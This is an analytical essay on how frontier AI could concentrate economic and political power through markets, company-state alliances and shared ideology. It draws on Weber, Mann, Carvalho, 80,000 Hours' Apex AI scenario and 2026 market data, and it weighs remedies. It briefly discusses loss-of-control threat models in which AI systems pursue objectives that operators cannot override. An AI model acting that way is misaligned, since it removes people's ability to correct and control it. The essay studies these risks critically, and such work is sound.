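# Concentration of power through AI: how states, companies and ideology could combine, and how to limit it

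## What does it mean to say that AI could concentrate power?

Artificial intelligence (AI) could concentrate power by shifting the ability to make and enforce important decisions from many people and institutions to a few, because those few own or direct the most capable AI systems. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers discuss this risk alongside accidents, criminal misuse and machines that escape human control. Rulers and rich people have long tried to add one kind of power to another, and elections, courts and competition law exist partly to stop them. AI might weaken several of these barriers at once.

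Power is already unevenly distributed. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections and that the three richest men have around $1 trillion between them. It also reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. AI would concentrate power if it made this distribution much more unequal. A rich company getting somewhat richer would hardly count. In the extreme case 80,000 Hours describes, a small number of people would make all the important decisions about the future.

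Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so a system at the frontier one year may look ordinary the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to describe systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs about as well as people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all of them. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) gives the usual reason for expecting superintelligence soon after AGI, which is that an AI that can improve itself gets better at doing so, and AI companies have large financial incentives to start that process.

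Compute is the specialised chips and data-centre capacity that companies use to train and run AI. Carvalho gives figures for its growth. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used about 4,000 times the compute of the leading image-recognition system of 2012. In 2022, Google's mathematics program Minerva used over 1,400 times as much as AlphaGo. Compute is also physical property, and its owner can refuse to rent it out.

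### Power and its forms

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Because power is a probability, a company that could cut off a hospital's software has power over the hospital even if it never does so. The basis of power could be money, soldiers, public office or a lead in AI.

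Weber defined authority more narrowly than power. It requires that people obey a command because it is a command. A monopolist who can dictate the terms of a sale has power, but Weber did not count that alone as authority. A big bank might force smaller banks into a cartel and still have only market power over them. It gains authority once its managers can give the other banks orders, supervise them, and expect obedience whatever the orders contain. Weber conceded that the transition is gradual, and much of the argument about AI concerns the cases between an indispensable supplier and a ruler.

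This broad definition covers several kinds of power. In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann argues that societies form around four sources of power (ideological, economic, military and political), each partly independent of the others. Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume the produce of nature, and works through production and markets. An AI company has economic power when other firms cannot do business without its models. In an interview with Jerónimo (2013), *Empires, globalizations, and historical sociology*, Mann described political power as the institutionalised regulation of a territory, backed by coercion that is mostly non-lethal and follows rules. Tax offices, licensing boards and courts exercise this kind of power.

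Ideological power is control over the broad systems of meaning through which people understand the world and hope to change it. Mann argues that it draws its strength from uncertainty, because people fill the gaps in their knowledge with beliefs that nobody can test scientifically. They do this most in a crisis, when the old institutions seem to be failing and the alternatives are untried. The belief that whichever country first builds superintelligence will run the world fits this description well. It may be true, but people must act on it before they can know.

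Whether military power deserves its own heading is a matter of dispute. Ralph Schroeder, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book of essays on Mann, calls the separation from political power contentious. The sociologist G. William Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, gives Mann's historical reasons for it:

- The earliest states had little or no military capability.
- Most historical states did not control every armed force on their territory.
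- Some armies made conquests without any state directing them.
- Even an army that officially serves the state usually stands apart from its other institutions, and so can overthrow the politicians.

*The rule of war*, a post on the geography blog Geographical Imaginations, objects that Mann's picture of armed force as barely bound by rules does not fit modern armies, which have bureaucracies and lawyers. For AI, it makes sense to count armed force as part of the state's power while the state commands it, and to treat it separately when asking whether the state still commands it.

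These four sources are analytical categories, and Mann (2012) says in *Globalizations* that they never exist in pure form. Domhoff compares power to energy because any kind can turn into any other. A company that spends its AI profits on lobbying is trying to convert economic power into political power, but the theory does not guarantee that it will succeed. Mann told Jerónimo that he had given up on ranking the four by their overall causal weight, because each can appear primary in some periods and places. The claim that AI wealth must lead to political rule therefore needs evidence about AI and about particular states.

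Mann also separates collective power, which people gain by cooperating, from distributive power, which some people hold over others. AI could help a society cure diseases and grow richer while most of its members lose any say in how it is run. Concentration is about distributive power, so one can worry about it without doubting the benefits of AI.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and divides power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds. Treating AI systems as actors helps when a system has made a decision and no official will take responsibility for it. But it can also draw attention away from the people who own and instruct the system, who matter most here.

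### Four arrangements of companies and states

People who write about AI and power often fail to distinguish between a concentrated market, a state that commands companies, companies that have captured a state, and an alliance between a state and companies. A hypothetical case, changed one step at a time, shows how these differ.

Suppose a single company, Halden, sells the AI model that most of a country's hospitals, banks and schools run on. Halden raises its prices by a third, and its customers complain but pay. The competition authority opens a case, a judge agrees to hear it, and the tax office buys its software from a smaller rival. This is a concentrated market. Like Weber's monopolist, Halden dictates terms to its customers, but the state can still say no to it.

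Now parliament passes an emergency law that lets the interior minister decide who may use the model and which questions it must refuse. Halden sues, loses and complies. Its market share and profits have not changed, but the state now commands the company, because the minister makes decisions that Halden used to make.

In a second version of this example, there is no emergency law, but Halden's lawyers draft the country's licensing rules for AI. Senior staff at the regulator expect their next job to be at Halden, and the licence costs more than any rival can pay. Economists call this regulatory capture. The country might look much the same as under the emergency law, with extensive rules and one supplier, but now the company directs the regulator instead of taking orders from the government. Limits on the minister's powers, which could help under the emergency law, would do little here because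 the regulator takes its rules from Halden.

In the alliance, there is no revolving door between Halden and the government, and both stay independent. The government gives Halden cheap electricity, public land and an exemption from competition law. Halden gives the government first use of every new model, a large share of its tax revenue, and software for searching citizens' messages. Neither side gives the other orders, but the competition authority closes its case because a weaker Halden would mean a weaker army, and Halden stops contesting demands for its customers' data because its next data centre needs a permit.

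A state-company alliance is a lasting arrangement in which the two strengthen each other and also stop acting as checks on each other. If the army buys Halden's model through an open tender while the competition case goes ahead, that is ordinary procurement, because the state is still checking the company. To tell the two apart, it helps to ask who can refuse whom, and who still has a reason to. In an alliance, either side could refuse but neither gains by it. This makes the arrangement hard to spot, since it doesn't require a coup or a bribe, or perhaps even a broken law.

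Mutual benefit alone does not produce this result. Domhoff describes how European merchants lent states the money for larger armies and got protection and new markets in return, so that capitalism and the nation-state grew powerful together. He adds that tension between economic and political elites existed from the start. How complete an alliance is depends on how much each side still checks the other.

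### The argument

The case for worrying about AI starts from a concentrated market, passes through an alliance, and ends with everybody outside it. In steps:

1. AI concentrates economic power.
2. Governments and AI companies have reasons to merge.
3. A shared ideology binds the merged parties and justifies the merger to everyone else.
4. The usual checks on power weaken.
5. So power could become concentrated to an unprecedented degree and be hard to disperse.
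6. Regulation can reduce the risk at acceptable cost.

Carvalho describes most of these steps. In his scenario, policymakers who fear foreign rivals and badly need growth create a separate legal sphere for AI. The companies inside it, which already benefit from what he sees as AI's distinctive features, absorb much of the wider economy, and security concerns then turn them into public-private partnerships within the security state. He calls this a "tail risk", meaning one of the worst outcomes that might happen, and allows that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. He does not settle how unlikely the scenario is. Within a page, he writes of considering extraordinary consequences "however unlikely" and of an "increasingly likely" possibility that AI sets off disastrous feedbacks.

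80,000 Hours illustrates how AI could concentrate power with a story about an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a classified council, and Apex secures three of its nine seats. By 2032 the president wants to block a merger that would give Apex 60% of the compute behind American AI systems. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would lead to collapse and let China overtake the US, and the attempt to block the merger fails. By 2035 Apex and its merger partner could seize the council outright but have no need to. State control of companies has gradually turned into something close to corporate capture of the state. The story shows that these steps can fit together, but it isn't evidence that they will. 80,000 Hours says that concentration is "not a foregone conclusion", because the number of frontier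 companies might grow, laggards might catch up, and AI might make direct democracy easier.

The premise about ideology draws on Weber. He thought that a ruler whose staff is held together only by material interest is in a relatively unstable position, and that every system of authority therefore cultivates a belief in its own legitimacy. In Halden's case, an alliance based only on contracts might end when one party gets a better offer. But Weber also allowed that a ruling group can be so secure, and its subjects so helpless, that it stops even pretending to be legitimate. The merger might therefore survive without a shared creed, though a creed would make it sturdier.

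Calling AI-driven concentration of power "unprecedented" needs some care, because the fusing of different kinds of power is old. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Centralized Societies* defines chiefdoms, which have existed all over the world, by the fusing of economic, political, religious and military power in one person. The novelty would therefore have to lie in scale and permanence. Domhoff notes that in many early societies ordinary people held would-be rulers in check by resisting them or moving to another group. Later rulers still needed a staff willing to carry out their orders, as Weber observed. If AI could do the staff's work, that check would weaken. Permanence can be judged by whether people keep any realistic means of restoring their influence, a standard taken from the account of permanent disempowerment in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026).

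Several premises can each be likely even though they are unlikely to all be true. Someone who gives each of the first four a 70% chance, and treats them as independent, should put the chance of all four at about 24%. The premises are probably not independent, since a merger would itself weaken checks and a shared creed would encourage the merger, so the true figure could be a good deal higher. The premises are also not equally necessary. 80,000 Hours describes routes that need no merger, such as a company becoming so rich that it can bypass governments. Carvalho points out that his account of market concentration depends on the leaders having a moat, meaning something that stops rivals from catching up. His worry that elites will stop needing everyone else's labour doesn't depend on a moat. If frontier models were cheap and easy to copy, the premise about economic power would be much weaker,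 but much of the premise about checks would still hold. The claim about regulation is separate, because someone could accept the danger and still think the proposed remedies are too costly or likely to give the state more power.

### When the AI does what it is told

AI could concentrate power without malfunctioning. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction and give it a chapter, but they do not give one to concentration of power. Carvalho calls loss of control a genuine concern but sets it aside because his question is "who controls those who control the AI". Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish human misuse from loss of control, observing that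 misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended.

Suppose Halden's model never errs and never disobeys. The minister asks it to rank every citizen by how likely they are to join a protest, and it finishes by the afternoon. If ten thousand clerks were given the same instruction, some would refuse, some would stall and at least one would tell a newspaper. In this case, a more obedient AI makes it easier to concentrate power. Engineers could get AI to do what its operators want and still leave this problem unsolved, or make it worse.

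The two dangers can still occur together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control is not always zero-sum, and that several parties can lose it at once. Halden and its government might shut the public out of every important decision and then find that they could not control the system either. The same paper cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that a failure in those services could spread to many companies at the same time.

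## Why might AI put economic power in a few hands?

Electricity, cars and the internet made some companies very rich, but none gave those companies control of most of an economy. Carvalho thinks AI could, because it has four features that earlier kinds of automation lacked or had only in part.

The machines of the industrial revolution took over manual tasks, and the people they displaced could move to jobs that needed more thought. AI automates cognitive work, and Carvalho fears that displaced workers may have no such jobs to move to. Besides affecting workers' bargaining power, automating cognitive work opens a very large market. A company that sells cognitive labour can compete for part of the wage bill of nearly every office, whereas a loom maker could sell only to weavers.

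AI is also a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a contract, check an invoice and answer a customer, so one supplier's price rise could affect many industries at once. Income from one industry can also pay for improvements that help the supplier sell to others. Carvalho suggests the physical equivalent would be a mobile robot that could do many different jobs in homes and factories, and the industrial revolution produced nothing like it.

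AI scales globally because customers can use a model through the cloud or download it. Distance therefore gives local firms little of the protection it once did from the best firm in the world. Amodei adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the resources used to train a powerful model could then run millions of copies of it. Whoever has the best model could therefore supply a very large AI workforce soon after training it.

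Finally, AI matters to national security in peacetime. Carvalho contrasts it with Henry Ford's factories, which became important to security when they switched from cars to bombers in the Second World War. A government that sees AI as a weapon has a reason to protect the leading companies from competition, or to restrict who else may build it.

These features make the prize larger, but they don't determine how many companies share it. If ten companies sold equally good models, all ten could sell to every industry in every country, and none could charge much more than its costs. Carvalho's account therefore depends on the leaders having a moat.

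### How concentration could spread

Carvalho uses the term "AI black hole" for AI companies absorbing the wider economy. One way they could do this is by buying land, as well as suppliers and customers such as power stations, chip makers and the firms that turn models into business software. Government backing would let AI companies borrow more cheaply, so they could outbid other buyers. Many of the firms they bought would also earn more inside the AI sector, because it would be more lightly regulated and the state would provide its security.

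Carvalho sees early signs of this in Amazon's purchase of a $650 million nuclear-powered data centre, Microsoft's agreement to buy fusion power that nobody can yet generate, and OpenAI's plan for its own chip. This evidence is fairly weak, since companies that need a lot of electricity have often secured their own supply. This route also depends heavily on government favours, so the argument partly assumes the alliance that its second premise is supposed to establish.

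An AI company can also enter its customers' markets by building its own product. The clearest case so far is software for writing code. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that sales of the AI labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. (Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in how this market looks.) Sales of all other AI coding tools grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion, so the labs don't yet seem to be driving independent companies out. But on those figures the labs' share of the market rose from less than a quarter to about 70%, and Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two companies share that 70%. A coding-tool company that rents its model from one of them now competes with its own supplier.

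The other route is the hold-up problem, which arises when one side of a deal has to make an investment that is worth much less outside the deal. Suppose an insurance company spends $100 million a year on claims staff. Halden, the invented AI company from the previous section, offers to do most of the work for $20 million a year. The insurer would still spend $10 million a year on staff, plus a one-time $60 million on redundancy payments and new software. Switching would cut its total costs over three years from $300 million to $150 million, so the insurer switches.

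The insurer now can't recover the $60 million, and Halden can raise its price. If no other model is good enough, the insurer's only alternative is to go back to using people. Rehiring would cost $45 million on top of the $100 million a year, for an average of $115 million a year over three years. If the insurer stays with Halden, it still has to pay $10 million a year for staff, so Halden can charge up to $105 million a year.

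Now suppose a rival sells a slightly worse model for $20 million a year. Its extra mistakes would cost the insurer $10 million a year, and switching to it would cost $15 million once, or $5 million a year over three years. Halden can then charge at most $35 million a year.

| Situation | Halden's yearly fee | Insurer's total cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer never converts | none | $300 million |
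| It converts and Halden keeps its price | $20 million | $150 million |
| It converts and has no other model to turn to | $105 million | $405 million |
| It converts and a slightly worse model exists | $35 million | $195 million |

If Halden has a rival, the most it can charge is the rival's price, plus what Halden's better quality is worth to the customer, plus the cost of switching. The insurer loses some of its gain but is still far better off than before. If Halden has no rival, the insurer ends up worse off than if it had never adopted AI. An insurer that expected this would refuse to convert or would insist on a long contract first, so the hold-up problem could slow the spread of AI as well as shift the profits. But long contracts are hard to write when the model may be out of date within months.

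Carvalho expects industries built on repetitive cognitive tasks, such as accounting, customer support and consulting, to be at risk first. He also points out that competition offers no protection if rivals raise prices together, which would be easier if the government limited their number and exempted them from parts of competition law.

In 2026 most businesses seem able to switch to a rival AI supplier. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) describes a marketplace where customers reach models from dozens of labs through a single interface, which makes changing models easy. Customers may instead become locked in by the tools around the model. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a small survey of the platforms companies use to build AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks). Of 75 companies that used OpenAI's tools,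 52 had made them their main platform, compared with 17 of 45 for Anthropic's. Companies evidently try several platforms but build mainly on one, and they would presumably find it harder to move a business process to another platform than to change a subscription.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes that the loop of AI improving AI has already started. He says AI writes much of the company's code, which makes its progress substantially faster. If the loop compounded only for the leading company, rivals might become unable to close even a small lead.

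The best outside evidence that AI is speeding up AI development comes from the evaluation organisation METR, which studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. The speed estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models.

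Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the research labour, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's ability depends on both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to be perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of algorithmic improvement grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times the labour. The easy ideas also run out sooner when research speeds up. Cotra guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

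*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar formula, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If experimental compute stays fixed, ten times the labour gives only about 3.5 times the progress. Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more experimental compute as its researchers sped up, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

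If AI progress depended only on labour, the company with the best AI researcher would pull away. If experiments count for nearly as much, a company that is behind can make up part of the gap by paying for more of them, but only if it has the money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the financial side of the loop, where revenue pays for compute and compute brings in more revenue. By Todd's count, the revenue of the frontier companies (leaving out Google's Gemini) grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in 2026.

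Faster research can widen the leader's advantage in ability even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a follower is six months behind and passes through the same stages as the leader, including the speed-up from AI. It reaches each stage six months late, but if the pace has doubled, those six months contain twice as much progress, so the gap in ability is wider. The lag grows if the leader can keep its gains to itself, and shrinks if followers can copy its methods or rent its models for their own research.

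The leading companies do seem to keep a good deal to themselves. Kaplan (2026) published data on how Anthropic's models have improved since 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on that data, Anthropic has three unreleased models, and the newest, from November, scores well above the best one it sells. Rivals can't buy access to that model, and anyone who compares only public models will underestimate Anthropic's lead. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

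But Anthropic isn't the only company speeding up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although improvement in its models' abilities hasn't sped up to match. This looks more like a small group of companies pulling ahead of the rest than one company doing so alone.

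### Moat or no moat

In Carvalho's moat scenario, frontier AI still needs heavy capital spending and proprietary knowledge, so profits flow to a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, and a black hole becomes possible. In the no-moat scenario, even AGI is cheap to build and run. Small organisations have their own AGI, every country can afford sovereign AI (systems it controls and can run without another country's permission), and no company can threaten to cut off anyone's access.

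Carvalho wrote in January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had made the no-moat scenario look much more likely. DeepSeek reportedly trained its V3 model for $5.58 million, probably less than a tenth of what American companies had spent, by Carvalho's estimate. Its R1 model followed within weeks. A week after R1 came out, the chip maker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a single day, according to the blogger Nicolas (2026) in *The moat is moot*.

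Nicolas also gives the economic argument against a moat. If models are interchangeable, competition should push their price down to the cost of running them, which is also falling. The price of a given level of ability drops about tenfold a year. Text as good as that of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, cost $60 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. Nicolas accepts this about individual models but argues that the companies can still profit, because customers pay for the newest level of ability and a lab can keep supplying it. On this view a leader has to stay ahead of its rivals, which takes more effort than relying on a moat but may be nearly as profitable.

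Kaplan's figures from December 2026 are relevant to both parts of the moat. According to Radar Digital, he said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms. Training after pretraining also explains some gains. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but also a lower score, 137 against 149.

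More organisations can afford a frontier training run than people had assumed, which favours the no-moat scenario on capital. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) worries in *backslashN's Shortform* that computing clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more.

The same figures are evidence that knowledge can protect a leading company from competition. If better algorithms explain the gains, a rival with the same chips and worse algorithms will get a worse model. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, and that compute is still an important foundation for AI research. Methods can leak, or other people can rediscover them, so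 a company probably has to keep finding better ones to maintain this advantage.

Cheap training also doesn't make an AI company cheap to run. A lab has to pay for experiments and failed runs before the final one, and then for the compute that serves its customers. Carvalho had noted that advanced uses might need a lot of compute even if training didn't. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the Menlo report, gives an estimate of $102.5 billion a year for spending on model development in 2026. Single projects can be larger still. Stargate, which OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 to build AI infrastructure in the United States, had a headline figure of $500 billion.

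Labs behind the leaders catch up quickly. OpenRouter reports that in January and February 2026 only a few labs had models that worked well as agents, and that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, became good enough as the year went on. Open-weight models' share of the tokens on its marketplace rose from 31% at the start of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026. This suggests that they trail the leading models by months on much everyday agent work, though it is little evidence of how far behind they are on the hardest tasks.

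### Where the money goes

Closed models still take nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, which implies that customers there pay roughly seven to ten times as much per token for them as for open models. This suggests that closed models have some competitive advantage, since otherwise spending should roughly track usage. The Menlo survey found the same pattern among American businesses, though open models had a much smaller share, with 19% of usage and 4% of spending. The average price per million tokens was about $0.70 for closed models and $0.13 for open ones. Open models' share of usage is probably so much higher on OpenRouter because it attracts developers who like to shop around.

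Menlo's estimates of what businesses spend on access to models through programming interfaces show how few companies collect this money:

| Company | 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| All others | 12% | 5% |

Together, the top three now take 95%. In the wider market for business AI, which includes applications, frontier labs' share rose from 50% to 69% in a year, while total spending grew more than fivefold to $177 billion. TechRadar's *Anthropic is the 'Apple of AI'* reports that Anthropic took in more than any competitor in July 2026 even though its tokens cost more. The market for frontier models therefore looks highly concentrated, and the companies that make them have some power over prices.

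However, no company's position looks safe. Google lost more than half its share of this spending in a year. Anthropic has a comfortable lead in the spending, but it was the main agent platform for only 11% of the companies in Marshall's survey, behind OpenAI at 33% and Google at 24%. Customers in 2026 can choose among a few strong sellers whose ranking keeps changing, which is much better for them than having only one.

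The business of running open-weight models for customers is more open to new companies. The number of companies doing this on the marketplace OpenRouter rose from 78 to 131 in a year, and several often offer the same model. The average price per token there fell 84% between early January and late November.

Carvalho suggests that even if companies that make AI models have no lasting advantage over competitors, profits might collect in applications, as they did on the internet, where Google, Facebook and Amazon did better than the companies that supplied the equipment. AI labs have taken most of the coding market, but older software companies are winning in other fields. Menlo puts the established vendors' share at 91% in IT, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources, all higher than a year earlier. This keeps the money in those fields away from the AI labs, but it may go to companies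 that were already large.

The competition that holds prices down could also be fragile. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their weaker rivals. Most open-weight competition comes from China, whose models account for 89% of what American businesses spend on open models. A single family, Moonshot's Kimi, accounts for 61%. Carvalho notes that a government could shield firms from competition by restricting who may develop or use AI on grounds of national security. If the US government barred American businesses from using Chinese models, American labs would lose most of their open-weight competition without having to improve their own models.

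## Why might governments and AI companies join forces instead of checking each other?

A government that shielded its AI companies by banning Chinese models might hope for a stronger industry in return. The same government can also sue those companies, tax them or cut off their electricity. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, object to treating states and AI companies as natural enemies. They sort what each does to the other into four cells, according to who acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other side. In each cell they look for political means (such as laws and propaganda), economic means (such as subsidies and fines) and technical means (such as control of chips and data centres). Here is one mechanism from each cell:

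| | Strengthens the other side | Weakens the other side |
|---|---|---|
| The state acts | It gives AI companies priority access to chips, energy and public compute | It brings competition cases and imposes heavy fines |
| A company acts | It supplies software for surveillance and political monitoring | It threatens to move abroad if the rules get stricter |

For an alliance to form, governments and companies must strengthen each other (the left-hand column) and also stop weakening each other (the right-hand column). Singh and Reuel don't show this happening, since they illustrate each cell with a separate case, such as the European Union's regulations for one and the Chinese company DeepSeek's censorship for another. They also don't measure how much power anyone gains, and they leave out how each side responds. A police force that buys surveillance software gets stronger at first, but may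 later be unable to work without its supplier. The matrix lists what could happen but doesn't explain why the two sides would stop weakening each other.

### How an AI complex could form

Carvalho argues that governments' need for money could lead them to side with AI companies. Rich countries, he says, have promised pensions and health care that they can't afford without faster growth and can't withdraw without a political crisis. AI seems to offer that growth, so a government in this position that also fears China may want AI to succeed more than it wants to restrain it. Carvalho uses the term "AI complex" for a merged sphere of AI companies, security agencies and government finance. He expects it to grow through "myopic step-by-step adaptation", without anyone planning it.

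Cooperation begins with exemptions from ordinary rules. Limits on land use and electricity constrain data centres, and copyright and privacy law constrain the collection of training data. If a government lifts these limits, AI companies can build sooner and more cheaply. The government gets growth at home and keeps the data centres from going to non-democratic countries. Authors and people living near data centres, who bear much of the harm, can go to court or vote against the politicians responsible, so ordinary politics probably has its best chance of stopping the process at this stage.

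Exemptions don't have to favour big companies. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine*, the free-market writer Clyde Wayne Crews sees the danger in subsidies, standards boards and public-private partnerships, which he thinks help a few firms dominate while smaller ones struggle with the paperwork. On that view, deregulation would weaken the complex that Carvalho fears. The effect of an exemption depends largely on whether newcomers can use it too.

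Public finance is another reason they might join forces. Carvalho points out that the chips alone for Colossus, a supercomputer owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, cost three to four billion dollars. Companies would welcome cheaper capital, and a government that provides it can keep out foreign governments, which might want the data centres on their own soil, where the models would be easier to steal. The main obstacle is that private investors have been willing to pay. Private AI investment in the US reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which nevertheless describes the frontier labs as commercially fragile because borrowing far exceeds earnings. If investors lost confidence, companies would find public money much more attractive.

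Financial ties also change the state's motives. Suppose the government owns 10% of Halden, the invented AI company, and Halden is worth $900 billion. A competition ruling that cut Halden's value by a third would cost the public $30 billion. The competition authority might still bring the case, but the finance ministry would have a reason to hope it didn't. Taxes could have a similar effect. Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall as workers lose their jobs, so the government will have to strike a deal with AI companies to raise more from profits. The companies would then gain a say in how the government spends the money.

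A government that pays for AI may also want to choose who builds it. Carvalho argues that competition cuts the profits that reward investment and tempts companies to neglect safety. A race with another country also changes which investments look best. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some test, four others score 60, and China's best scores 103. The same money could raise the top American model by 5 points or each of the other four by 10. Investors might prefer to improve the four, which could then do plenty of profitable everyday work. A government that cares only about having the best model would fund the top one, because the extra 5 points would put it ahead of China's. Carvalho calls this a "maxmax" strategy.

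When a government backs one AI company, that company gains protection from rivals, and the government has fewer companies to supervise. But the companies it passes over have good reason to object, and enough money and lawyers to fight back. Carvalho thinks the public may have to rely on this kind of rivalry within the elite. Backing one company would also make little sense if cheap models let many others match it. Carvalho's example of picking winners is the Stargate project, but it's unclear how much of it the state is paying for. Singh and Reuel describe it in one place as an intended investment by the US Department of Energy and in another as led by the private sector.

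Companies need the state most for security. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a thief could copy it without entering the building. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that labs could use private money to defend themselves against highly sophisticated attackers within two to three years, but that holding off a hostile state with a billion-dollar budget would take at least five years and the active help of national security agencies. A company might need this help even if it wants nothing to do with the army. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private lab, as an extension of American state power.

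In return for protecting an AI company, the government could learn what the company has built and try to keep any new weapons out of private hands. This arrangement would be hard to prevent if models became dangerous enough, but the state and the company wouldn't have to merge. The state could set the same security standards for every lab and help all of them comply. Secrecy is a larger threat to checks on power than the arrangement itself, because courts and journalists can't object to what they don't know about.

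Carvalho's final step is a merger with the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and their contractors. The armed forces would get the best models, and the companies would get a customer that can't easily leave. Some of the obstacles are practical. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes a private sector split between established defence contractors and companies with little experience of working for the government. Staff can also refuse to do military work. Google's employees made the company withdraw from a Pentagon project in 2018, although by 2025 it was publicly promoting such work, according to the think tank Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026).

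A state could join forces with AI companies without owning them. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats government control as a continuum, with formal seizure at the far end. Well short of that, officials could claim the right to decide who has access to a model and when the company may release it. If officials made all such decisions, the state would be commanding the companies rather than allied with them.

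### Project Fortress, turn by turn

The story about Apex AI that 80,000 Hours tells is a much faster version of this process. The classified council in it runs a programme called Project Fortress. Each turn in the story depends on an assumption that could fail:

| Turn in the story | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| 2029: Apex's AI matches human scientists at AI research, and progress takes off | Automated researchers can speed up progress enormously despite limited compute for experiments |
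| Rivals, including Chinese ones, follow within months, and the US puts all its AI development under the council | Fear of China leads to centralisation, and Congress, the courts and other companies allow it |
| Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers | The government neither insists on a second supplier nor keeps suppliers off the council |
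| By 2032: AI companies generate most federal tax revenue | AI replaces many workers within about three years, and the government manages to tax the profits |
| The president's proposal to block Apex's merger with Paradox AI dies | Nobody can show that Apex's models favour Apex, or give the president a second opinion that carries as much weight |
| By 2035: the US economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated | The benefits of AI hardly spread abroad, even to China |

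The stagnation abroad is hard to reconcile with the start of the story. In 2029, Chinese companies are only months behind, and the US sets up the council because it fears they will overtake. Yet six years later, China is no longer a serious competitor. If the tripling starts in 2029, the US economy would also have to grow by about 20% a year. If China kept up, it would remain an outside check on whoever ran the council.

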